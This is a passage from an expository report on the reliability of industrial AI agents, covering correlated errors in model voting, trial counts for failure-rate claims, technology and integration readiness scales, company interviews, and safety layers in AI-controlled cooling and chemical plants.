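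Tunctürk and colleagues tested shared causes of failure and found they had little effect. Even at the maximum setting, the upper end of the vote's interval rose only from 6.2% to 7.2%. But they defined the shared part as a fraction of the best model's failures, and that model hardly failed. Their formula leaves out a weakness shared by the other two models, which is what would defeat this vote.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers this case. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

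*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For Gemini and Qwen, the first term is 4.3%. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the text answers of pairs of models. With that moderate correlation, the total is 8.1%, so the two weaker models would outvote the best one nearly twice as often as they would with no correlation.

The voted answer was wrong once, on acetone. A Gemini call had failed, leaving only two models, and the program's fallback rule kept a code only if both reported it. Qwen omitted one code, so the system dropped that code. The fault tree had no branch for a missing model, so a company should test the voting program with one model switched off. It could also send cases where the models disagree to a person, which Tunctürk and colleagues suggest but did not try.

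All 37 failures by single models were omissions. Gemini returned no codes in its failures, and Qwen left out one code in each of its. A rule that kept every code reported by at least one model would apparently have given the right answer in every run, because GPT-5-mini never missed a code. This rule is based on errors already seen, so it would need testing on new substances. It would also keep a false code even if only one model reported it. If three independent models each invented a code in 10% of their answers, about 27% of the combined answers would contain a false one. This may be worthwhile for hazard labels, since a missing warning is usually worse than an extra one.

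The calculated interval in the table assumes that the voting program fails on 0.1% of requests. If it failed on 5%, the vote's interval would be 8.3% to 10.8%, and the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

Tunctürk and colleagues picked the nine substances themselves, and only seven had several statements. Repeating each substance ten times added little information, since Qwen failed on three substances and did so in all ten runs of each. When they counted substances instead of runs, GPT-5-mini's interval widened to 0.4–33.5% and the vote's to 4.8–40.7%, so the data don't show which did better. The hazard classifications are also public, and the models may have taken some of them from training data instead of the page.

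The declared profile mattered less than the shortage of test data. Letting the share of single-statement substances vary from 5% to 35% widened the vote's interval from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

### How often models make the same mistake

Nine substances were too few to measure how often models make the same mistakes, but larger studies have done so. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

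Newer tests show similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Correlation reduces the number of opinions that a panel really contains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *φ*, the effective number of independent votes is

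*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

On Kohli's main test, *φ* was 0.39, so nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. By this formula, adding more similar models could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally good independent judges would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. The nine-model vote was 0.2 percentage points better than the best single judge on one test and 6.5 and 2.5 points worse on two others. Kohli chose sentences on which people also disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers.

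Using models from different companies can do little to reduce shared errors. In one of the comparisons by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another comparison, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the formula, correlation accounts for only part of the overlap, so a second model with a higher error rate can cancel the benefit of lower correlation. These comparisons used readings of the models' internal activity, but the same formula applies to written answers.

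*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when forecasting uncertain events, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Part of the models' correlation comes from surprising events, which make every forecaster wrong at once, rather than from the models themselves. The comparison with people is also loose because the human figure comes from other research.

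Correlations between pairs do not even settle how a vote of three will turn out. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Vote is wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | A, B and C wrong | A wrong | B wrong | C wrong | 1 question |
| Second group | None wrong | A and B wrong | A and C wrong | B and C wrong | 3 questions |

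In both groups, each model is wrong twice and each pair is wrong together once. The pairwise correlations are therefore identical, but the votes differ greatly.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a gap of this kind in 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted, although 17 problems is a small number to rely on. On a set of science questions, at least one model was almost always right when the models could choose from a list of answers, but all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions when they had to write their own. Listing hazard codes from a page is closer to writing an answer than to choosing one from a list.

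Chen also tried every trio from a pool of 15 models. On average, a trio's vote scored 2 percentage points lower than its best member on easier questions and 10 points lower on harder ones. But among models of similar quality, a mixed trio beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. Voting is therefore more promising when a company has several models that are about equally good and fail on different inputs.

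### Voting between programs

Some plants may prefer to have models write several versions of a control or checking program and let the versions vote. Researchers have studied this idea, N-version programming, since the 1970s. In 1986, Knight and Leveson showed that programs written separately by 27 people failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

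Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs written by coding agents on a million inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs drew a circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them. The programs that made this mistake were written in different programming languages and by models from different companies.

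Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. One program failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of all single-program failures, while no trio failed more than 419 times. Because 27 of the 48 programs never failed, a trio could not beat the best of them, and the benefit of voting was again protection against choosing a bad program.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of 224 programming problems, reports that a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell to 24% when one model wrote all five programs. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, which may be the inputs for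 which plant operators most want a second opinion.

### How many trials a claim needs

The hazard study's nine substances are far too few to support a claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 requests. An agent that fails exactly that often passes *n* independent trials without a failure with probability 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

An agent with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to complete that many trials without a failure. After about 3,000 failure-free trials, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, *n* failure-free trials support an upper limit of about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

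| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A dairy agent that approves ten milk batches a day would need 300 days without an error to support the third claim. A single failure would raise the requirement from about 3,000 trials to about 4,700, if the dairy left the agent unchanged. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Demonstrating that rate with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 trials without a failure.

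The trials must also be independent. Suppose a company tests 300 records ten times each, and the correlation between runs on the same record is 0.5. Kohli's formula for votes also applies to repeated runs, so each group of ten counts as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent trials. The 3,000 runs then count as about 545 independent trials and support a limit of about 1 in 180. For the seven substances with several hazard statements, the limit for GPT-5-mini would be 35% if each substance counted as one trial.

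*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that, in some scenarios, an assessor who doubts that test results are independent should have less confidence after a test with no failures than after one with a few. A likely reason is that a long run of successes could also occur if results came in clusters and the test had not yet reached a cluster of failures.

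*Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) describes how to derive a limit for a whole system from separate tests of its parts. If three agents failed independently, a vote could reduce the number of trials needed. Each agent could fail 1.8% of the time and the vote would still fail only once in 1,000, so about 160 trials per agent without a failure would seem to be enough.

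But if a tenth of each agent's failures had a shared cause, that cause alone would make the vote fail 0.18% of the time, and the total failure rate would be about 0.26%, well over the target. To rule this out, a company would have to show that shared failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, which again takes about 3,000 trials of all three agents on the same inputs. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a company should not skip these trials by assuming that the agents fail independently.

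### After an update or a change in use

Three thousand clean trials are evidence only about the version tested. An update may remove old faults and add new ones, and the earlier trials cannot show whether it has. Zhao counts prompts, data retrieval, filters and request routing as part of the version, so a plant could invalidate its own evidence by editing a prompt. Tunctürk and colleagues accessed GPT-5-mini and Gemini through their general names, without specifying a dated version. This lets a provider change the model while a plant's settings stay the same.

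Some of the old evidence may still count. Salako and Zhao describe earlier methods for carrying it over when an assessor has good reason to believe that the new system fails no more often than the old one. If a plant knows the right answers to its recorded cases, it could test this by running them through the new version, which is much quicker than waiting for 3,000 new cases. But if engineers have used the recorded cases to adjust the prompt, a good result is weaker evidence of how the system will handle new inputs.

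A change in the mix of inputs weakens the evidence even if the software stays the same. Suppose 30 of the dairy's 3,000 trials involved restarting after a breakdown, and all of them succeeded. Thirty trials without a failure support only the claim that restarts fail no more than about 9.5% of the time. This hardly mattered while restarts were 1% of the work. If old equipment raises their share to 20%, the trials no longer rule out an overall failure rate of 0.20 × 9.5% = 1.9%, nineteen times the 0.1% originally claimed. Testing 300 restarts without a failure would lower that figure to 0.2%.

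## Readiness of published systems and practice in twelve companies

Three thousand trials without a failure support the same statistical limit on the failure rate whether they were run in a simulator or on a production line, but the production-line trials are better evidence about a plant. Engineers grade this difference with technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step scale from basic principles to proven operational use. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, agency researcher Stan Sadin devised a seven-level version in 1974. NASA adopted nine levels in the 1990s, and other agencies and many companies now use them with small changes.

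The examples in the table are invented. They follow an agent that schedules a dairy's bottling lines.

| TRL | Evidence | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Researchers report that language models can put jobs in a workable order. |
| 2 | A concept for using them | An engineer sketches an agent that schedules bottling. |
| 3 | Proof that the critical function works | A model schedules a handful of made-up orders. |
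| 4 | Parts work in a laboratory | The agent and its tools schedule a made-up dairy. |
| 5 | Parts work in realistic conditions | They cope with the gaps and errors in the dairy's own past orders. |
| 6 | A model of the system works in realistic conditions | The agent schedules a simulated copy of the plant from live data. |
| 7 | A prototype works in conditions of use | It schedules one real line for a few weeks. |
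| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | It passes acceptance tests on every line. |
| 9 | The system has proved itself in operation | It has scheduled the plant through several ordinary seasons. |

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, wrote its *TRA Guide* for managers of large technology projects. The guide advises waiting until a technology reaches at least level 6, and preferably level 7, before building it into a product. It also counts an existing technology as new if it is used in a new way. A language model that millions of people use to draft letters would therefore still need an assessment before being used to schedule milk production.

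A technology can also lose its level when it is redesigned. NASA gives the example of the space shuttle's fuel cells, which had reached level 9. If an engineer proposed a major improvement, the new design would start at level 1 while the old one stayed at 9. Giving an agent a newer language model would not send it all the way back to level 1, but its operating record would still come from the old version. The jagged engine nozzles that make some airliners quieter took about seven years to get from concept to commercial use, which a NASA manager called "almost meteoric". Developers replace language models far more often than every seven years, so an agent may never build up a long record with any one of them.

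### Eighty-eight published systems

In a review published in May 2026, Henkel and colleagues used the TRL scale to rate the maturity of industrial agents built on language models and similar systems. Their search on 8 September 2025 found 2,341 unique publications. A language model scored the titles and abstracts for relevance, and the researchers then read the promising papers in full and kept 88. Of these, 14 (15.9%) described systems at levels 1–3, 66 (75.0%) at levels 4–6 and 8 (9.1%) at levels 7–9.

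Most of the published systems are laboratory prototypes or early trials. Even the eight highest-rated systems may not be in routine use, since level 7 requires only a prototype.

The 9.1% is a share of publications, and the share among systems that companies have built could be quite different. Henkel and colleagues excluded purely conceptual papers, which removes work from the bottom of the scale. Some work at the top may be missing too, because companies can keep a working system confidential or see no reason to write a paper about it.

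The coding is also uncertain, because papers often do not state a level and the reviewers had to infer it from the description of the tests. Only eight systems are in the top band, so a few changed judgements would alter its share considerably. The share would rise from 9.1% to 14.8% if five papers coded as level 6 should have been coded as level 7, and fall to 3.4% if five of the eight should have been coded as level 6.

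Only 19 of the 88 papers concern the control of production and manufacturing. Another 34 cover power grids, cloud computing, transport and other operations, 28 cover engineering and design, and 7 cover logistics. The overall figures therefore do not measure how ready agents are for factories.

The review also compares the new agents' abilities with those in an earlier survey of 145 publications on conventional software agents and digital twins:

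| Share of publications with evidence of the ability | Conventional | New | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting with people | 28.8% | 65.9% | +37.1 |
| Dealing with uncertainty | 6.7% | 42.0% | +35.3 |
| Adapting | 32.2% | 55.7% | +23.5 |
| Learning | 22.0% | 42.0% | +20.0 |
| Responding in real time | 15.3% | 30.7% | +15.4 |
| Keeping an internal model up to date | 22.0% | 12.5% | −9.5 |
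| Negotiating | 42.4% | 3.4% | −39.0 |

The gains are in the expected places, since a language model can talk to an operator and get useful information from an incomplete fault report. The drop in the second-to-last row deserves more attention than it gets. An agent with outdated information about the plant can give a sensible command at the wrong time, as the maintenance agent did when it booked a cleaning on a line that was no longer free.

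These figures are based on what papers report, so they do not measure how well any system performs. Henkel and colleagues accepted claims of "real-time" operation even when a paper gave no response time. The two surveys also chose their papers differently, which may explain some of the changes. The share of papers with evidence of robustness changed little, and was about a third among the new papers. In both generations, most papers did not show that their system kept working, or degraded gently, when one component failed.

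### A scale from simulation to certification

A simulated system and a machine on a laboratory bench can both end up in the middle of the TRL scale, although the step from one to the other is large. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026), in *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation in Smart Manufacturing*, proposed a shorter scale in August 2026 that separates them. They designed it for multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several control programs learn by trial and error to work together, with a language model added to help them plan, communicate or choose actions. They then graded nine published works with it:

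| Level | Evidence | Works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulation only | 8 |
| 2 | A detailed digital twin of a specific system, with a stated gap between simulation and reality | 0 |
| 3 | A limited trial on physical equipment | 1 |
| 4 | Continuing use in live production, with results such as throughput or downtime | 0 |
| 5 | Certified safety-critical use | 0 |

The only physical trial used small tabletop robots that moved in formation, which is not a manufacturing task. The nine works in the sample also vary widely. One has no language model, another concerns energy trading, and a third was tested on general coordination problems. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt say the sample is too small and varied for statistical comparisons and does not show that language models are harder to deploy. They also cite one conventional MARL system, without a language model, that reached level 4.

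The scale is still useful outside its original subject. Köhle and colleagues' block-assembly agents would rank at level 1 unless somebody measured how far the simulation departs from the real line. Xia's agents, which ran a laboratory production line, would rank at level 3. DaimlerChrysler's engine line, which used fixed rules, reached level 4 more than twenty years ago.

Level 5 is less well defined. It includes systems "explicitly designed to undergo" certification as well as those that have passed it, so an untried design could rank above a line that has run for years. It would be safer to record certification separately. The same applies to the authority the agent had during the trial, because an agent that only advised operators and one that moved valves could both be at level 4.

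### Mature agents with an immature interface

Both scales grade one technology or one complete system. Neither provides a method for grading a system whose parts have each been tested separately, which is how a plant often acquires its agents. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) gives NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter as an example of the danger. Engineers had evaluated two of its technologies independently, but one used metric units and the other English units, and the mismatch contributed to the loss of the spacecraft.

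As a remedy, Sauser and others proposed in 2006 to grade each connection as well as each part, using an integration readiness level (IRL) for the connections. The table applies the nine levels of the scale's later version to a hypothetical link between a dairy's stock agent and its scheduling agent.

| IRL | Requirement | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers have chosen a medium | The agents will exchange messages over the plant network. |
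| 2 | Each part can influence the other | A message from the stock agent prompts the scheduler to act. |
| 3 | They share a language | The scheduler can read the product and quantity in the message. |
| 4 | They check that data arrive as sent | It notices when a quantity is missing or altered. |
| 5 | They can control the connection | Either agent can open, maintain and close the exchange. |
| 6 | They can translate and structure information | Quantities have units, and the scheduler converts litres into bottles. |
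| 7 | The connection meets its requirements in tests | It copes with the number of orders on the busiest day. |
| 8 | It works in the complete system | The two agents pass a trial together on the real line. |
| 9 | It has proved itself in operation | They have worked together through normal production. |

Sauser and colleagues observe that many failed integrations never got past level 3, because engineers assumed that two technologies able to exchange information were fully integrated. This mistake is easier to make with language-model agents, since any of them can read a message from any other. Yang and Shi's orchestrator, for example, could send messages to the database agent, but most of its orders to change a record did not go through as issued.

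To grade the whole system, Sauser and colleagues combine the two scales into a system readiness level (SRL). They divide every level by 9, so that 1 is fully mature. The score for part *i* is then

*S*ᵢ = (*I*ᵢ₁*T*₁ + *I*ᵢ₂*T*₂ + …) / *n*ᵢ

*T*₁ is the technology level of part 1, and *I*ᵢ₁ is the integration level between parts *i* and 1. The integration level is 0 between unconnected parts and 1 between a part and itself. The divisor *n*ᵢ is the number of connections part *i* has, including the one to itself. The system's score is the average of its parts' scores.

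Suppose the dairy buys three agents, all at TRL 9. The scheduler and the maintenance agent have run together for years, so their link is at IRL 9. The link between the stock agent and the scheduler is at IRL 1, and the stock and maintenance agents have no link.

| Agent | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | (1 + 1/9) / 2 | 0.56 |
| Scheduling | (1/9 + 1 + 1) / 3 | 0.70 |
| Maintenance | (1 + 1) / 2 | 1.00 |
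| System | average of the three | 0.75 |

Every agent has the highest possible TRL, but the system scores 0.75. Sauser and colleagues place scores from 0.60 to 0.79 in the development and demonstration phase, scores from 0.80 to 0.89 in production, and higher scores in full operation. The two agents that share the bad link have the lowest individual scores, so these scores also help locate the problem.

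### The trouble with multiplying ranks

Despite its score of 0.75, the system cannot do its job, because the stock agent cannot yet send the scheduler any information. If the dairy added a fourth mature agent that writes maintenance reports and has a mature link to the maintenance agent, the average would rise to 0.81, which is in the production range, even though the link between the stock agent and the scheduler still would not work.

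This can also distort a development plan. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez's *System Maturity Indices for Decision Support in the Defense Acquisition Process* describes a five-year plan for a robot to service the Hubble Space Telescope. A program searched for the cheapest way to reach a series of rising target scores. By the second year the score had risen from 0.48 to 0.69, but the link between the software for approaching the telescope and the software for grasping it was still at its starting level of 2. The plan left most of the work on that link to the last year.

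Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, objects to the index's arithmetic because readiness levels are ordinal, which means they give an order but not the distances between levels. Level 6 is above level 5, but the step from 5 to 6 is not necessarily as large as the step from 8 to 9.

Which of two systems has the higher average level can depend on how the levels are numbered. If one system has two links at level 5, and another has one at level 2 and one at level 9, the averages are 5 and 5.5, so the second system seems more mature. But any other increasing numbers would express the same order. If the three levels were numbered 2, 7 and 10, the averages would be 7 and 6, and the first system would seem more mature.

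Multiplication also produces other odd results. Kujawski reworked a three-part example from Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez by adding one fully mature connection. This raised one part's score from 0.59 to 0.73, above that part's own technology level of 0.67. In *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013), Kujawski calls such operations on ordinal data "meaningless".

Sauser and colleagues compare their method to a student's grade average, which people find useful even though it also turns ranks into numbers. They advise looking at the individual scores as well as the average, and they accept that nobody should compare the scores of two different systems. In 2009 they wrote that the method still needed validation on real cases. Their defence is reasonable for tracking one project over time, but it doesn't justify a pass mark such as 0.80. The boundaries between stages are also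 unsettled, since Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez give two sets in the same presentation. The dairy's 0.75 counts as development under one and production under the other.

Kujawski suggests reporting the lowest technology level and the lowest integration level separately. For the three dairy agents, these are 9 and 1, which shows that the agents are mature but at least one link between them is not. A table of how many parts and links are at each level would also work. Kujawski adds that neither method estimates the time, cost or risk of reaching the next stage.

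Engineers are still considering the idea despite this argument. In January, INCOSE (2026), an association of systems engineers, published slides on whether integration and system levels convey the maturity of a complex system better than TRLs do. For agents, the integration levels are probably more valuable than the system levels. But if all three dairy agents run on the same language model, they can fail together without exchanging a message, and integration levels would not record that even if every link were listed.

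### What twelve companies use

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies. Such interviews can show what companies rely on, not just what researchers can build. Seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees, two had 100 to 1,000, and three had fewer than 100. The researchers, from Chalmers University of Technology and Malmö University in Sweden, asked about software development, so the results concern the people who write and maintain a company's programs. None of the reported agents controlled a plant.

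The study sorts each company by its most advanced practice in regular production use, and records experiments separately:

| Level | Name | Practice | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Individual use | Employees use tools that the company has not provided. | 0 |
| 1 | AI assistants | The company provides tools that help with tasks such as writing or explaining code. | 7 |
| 2 | Task agents | Agents handle specific, bounded tasks. | 4 |
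| 3 | Collaborative AI | Under human direction, agents hand parts of a job to one another across several phases. | 1 |
| 4 | System builders | Agents produce complete software from a general description. | 0 |
| 5 | Self-optimising AI | Agents monitor, repair and rewrite software by themselves. | 0 |

These levels describe how much work the agents take on, whereas a TRL describes how well a technology has been demonstrated. A coding assistant that a company has used every day for two years may be at TRL 9 but only at level 1 here. A laboratory demonstration of cooperating agents could be at level 3 and TRL 4.

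At level 1, the assistants generated, explained and debugged code, but employees had to supply the background again each time. Two practitioners said that for complex or unusual tasks, writing the code from scratch was quicker than checking the assistant's code. At level 2, agents reviewed code, wrote documentation or analysed logs. People or automatic tests checked the output before anything else depended on it. No practitioner reported an agent completing a whole stage of the work by itself.

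The level 3 company used several cooperating agents in cloud services for its clients. This was probably easier because the company had most of its information on one platform and few old systems to connect. Errors could still spread through longer exchanges, and people had to judge whether the output meant what it should.

### Four barriers

Four of the twelve companies had gone further in experiments than in regular practice. One of them, working under safety regulations, had built a group of agents to assess risks. The agents broke a malfunction into scenarios, rated the severity of each and drew up a table of requirements. The company could not use them for safety-related work because it would have had to document the limits of their behaviour, and a system whose answers vary has no such limits.

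Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found four recurring barriers. One was context. The facts an agent needs may be spread across code, requirements, design documents and regulations that different departments maintain, and together they can exceed what a model can use at once. A related barrier was proprietary content, which included the companies' own programming languages, hardware tools and internal definitions. Models worked less well on this content because little of it was in their training data.

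The third barrier was variation between runs, which made it hard to qualify an agent (formally establish that it is fit for its task). Tests and code-checking tools could catch particular errors but could not show that the program did what its users intended. The last barrier was confidentiality. Some companies could not send their data outside, so they ran smaller models on their own computers, and practitioners found these less capable than the large cloud models.

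The barriers also reinforce one another. A company that keeps its data in-house to protect it may have to use its weakest model on its most unusual code. One company built a searchable store of internal documents to help its agents, but had to keep updating it as the code changed. The company also needed its suppliers to keep old model versions available to reproduce earlier results.

Better models should reduce some of this. They can take in more material, and good small models may narrow the gap with cloud models. Better models are less likely to remove the need for qualification, because a company must still check whether a more capable agent is reliable enough for the task.

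### Human review as the bottleneck

For now, a person usually makes that judgement, one output at a time. All the level 2 companies required a human at least for verification, and one company under safety regulations required two people for each code review.

Human review limits how much time an agent can save. If a change to a program takes people six hours to write and two to review, an agent that writes it instantly reduces the total from eight hours to two. A better agent cannot reduce it further unless review becomes faster. If the rules require two reviewers for every change, the total falls from ten hours of people's time to four, a saving of 60% instead of 75%. Review may also take longer because nobody in the company wrote the code. Some practitioners feared losing track of their own programs as agents produced code faster than people could read it.

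The same agents can also relieve the bottleneck when the task is narrow. A practitioner at one level 2 company reported that code-review agents had cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. This is the company's own account and includes no controlled comparison.

The study relies entirely on interviewees' accounts, because Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues did not observe the work. They spoke to only one person at each of four of the large companies, and that person may not have known what other departments did. They also recruited through professional networks, which favoured people already interested in AI. A random sample of companies might well have shown less use of AI.

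It is unclear whether plant control would be easier or harder than software development. Developers can test a program and discard a bad change, while a dairy cannot recover spoiled milk. This suggests that plants will move more slowly, as they did with earlier agents. But some results in a plant are easier to check than the purpose of a program. For example, a thermometer can show whether the milk reached 72 °C without anyone interpreting what the agent meant.

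### Reports from factories

Manufacturers' reports are more optimistic than the interviews but less detailed. *Agent Manufacturing* (Zhang, 2026) reports that AI assistants can do part of the design work on familiar kinds of product, but the evidence it cites is Siemens's own material on its Industrial Copilot, an assistant used at the German company Thyssenkrupp. The paper also mentions that PepsiCo designs factories with NVIDIA's simulation software. In both examples AI helps with design, so neither is evidence that agents can run a production line.

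The US company Rockwell has a more direct interest in factory operation. It sells automation, so its Singapore plant also serves as a showcase. IndustryWeek's *Rockwell's Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026) reported in September that the plant uses AI ranging from long-established machine learning to new agentic systems. "Agentic" can describe anything from a chatbot for technicians to closed-loop control, so a buyer would have to ask which it was.

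Zhang argues that agents will eventually take over much of the coordination that planners and engineers do now, but accepts that they are not yet reliable enough to do it unsupervised. Zhang also notes a Chinese plan for 1,000 industrial agents by 2027. Meeting that target would show how widely companies had installed agents but little about the agents' maturity, since all 1,000 could be pilots.

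IBM's Condition Insight, which only gives advice, is better documented than any of these. It also fits the pattern in the twelve companies, where agents progressed furthest when someone could check their work before it had consequences.

### Evidence to ask for

GAO describes a readiness assessment as more than a single number. It should rest on test reports and other evidence, and be credible, objective, reliable and useful to the people who have to decide. For a plant that is considering a group of agents, the following evidence would say more than a TRL alone:

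| Evidence | Reason to ask |
|---|---|
| The versions of the model, prompts and tools used in each trial | The record may belong to an earlier system. |
| The setting and length of each trial | A month in a simulator and a month on a live line can both appear as "one month of testing". |
| The agent's authority, and every decision that people changed | Supervision may have hidden errors. |
| Test results for each link between agents, tools and machines | The weakest link can stop the whole system. |
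| Failures and independent cases, for each kind of work | An average can hide a rare task that goes badly. |
| The models, data and services that the agents share | One fault could affect all of them. |
| What happened when engineers switched off a part | Most published systems have not shown that they can cope. |
| The hours people spent on review | The agent may move work to reviewers instead of saving it. |

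The record of changed decisions matters most when a plant wants to give an agent more authority. Suppose the dairy's scheduling agent spent a year only advising, and the planners changed 40 of its 1,000 proposals. The agent and the planners together may have reached TRL 9, but the agent has never run a line alone, and in closed-loop control all 40 proposals would have gone ahead unchanged. Some of the changes may have been matters of taste, and the planners may have missed some bad proposals. The dairy should find out why the planners made each change before it lets the agent schedule even one line without approval.

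## Three cases of AI allowed to act: cooling, distillation and a cloud service

Google, a Japanese chemical plant and Amazon have each let AI act on live systems and given their own accounts of the result. Google's AI runs data-centre cooling, the chemical plant's AI moves two valves on a distillation column, and Amazon's was a coding agent working on a cloud service. Each case involved a single AI working among ordinary software, permissions and people, not a full multi-agent system. The cases therefore mostly show what the layers around the AI have to do.

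### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 Google's AI for data centre cooling only gave recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from past sensor readings how to save energy. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to keep the recommendations within the site's operating limits.

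The 40% cut applies only to cooling energy. Evans and Gao equate it with a 15% cut in overhead, the energy a data centre uses beyond what its computers need. If a site used 20 units of energy on overhead for every 100 on computing, a 15% cut would save 3 units, or 2.5% of the site's total energy use.

Operators learned from the AI system's cooling recommendations but found them too much effort to carry out, so Google let the system act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. A program in the cloud reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends its choice to the data centre. The local control system checks the action and carries it out.

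The cloud program discards any action it is not confident about. Gamble and Gao give no formula, but Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar algorithm for commercial buildings. It trains several networks on the same data and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Let *μ* be their average prediction for some measurement, *σ* the spread of their predictions and *u* the upper limit. An action stays in consideration only if

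*μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*

where *α* sets the degree of caution. Suppose water must stay below 10 °C and *α* is 2. An action with a prediction of 9.0 °C and a spread of 0.2 passes, at 9.4. An action with a prediction of 8.8 °C and a spread of 0.8 fails, at 10.4, although its average prediction is cooler. The algorithm then picks the remaining action with the lowest energy use, again allowing for uncertainty. Occasionally it favours a less certain action, to learn what it does.

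Google also checks each action twice. The cloud program applies limits that the operators have defined, and the local control system then applies its own limits. The local check still works if the cloud program has a bug, but neither check would help if both sets of limits contained the same wrong temperature.

Such limits cannot rule out every bad result. Luo and colleagues' system had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. Software can guarantee that a temperature setting stays in range, but it can only predict whether the water temperature will stay in range. The limits on actions sometimes combined to leave the system with no permitted action.

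A controller therefore needs a fallback. Google's operators can end AI control at any time and return to the site's conventional rules. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. It makes the transfer smoothly because a sudden change of settings could disturb the cooling.

Gamble and Gao report savings of 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. They measured energy per unit of cooling against the site's past performance, so the figures are not comparable with the earlier 40%. Such a comparison can credit the AI with savings that came from other changes, such as mild weather or new pumps. They also confined the AI to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

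Luo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by alternating daily between the AI and a conventional controller for three months at each of two sites. They excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI saved 9% at a university campus and 13% at a mixed-use building. These results are better evidence than Google's 30%, but the equipment was different and engineers had tuned the conventional controllers beforehand, so the smaller savings do not show that Google's figure is wrong.

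*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the building trials as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) but not Google's data centres, because no public primary source shows that the controller there worked this way.

### Two valves at a chemical plant

The Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, formerly part of the chemical company JSR, purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. At one distillation column, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers could not do this well. ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura says in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* that the company wanted to use the method on an unsolved problem and left alone the controllers that already worked. The automation company Yokogawa sponsored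 the coverage.

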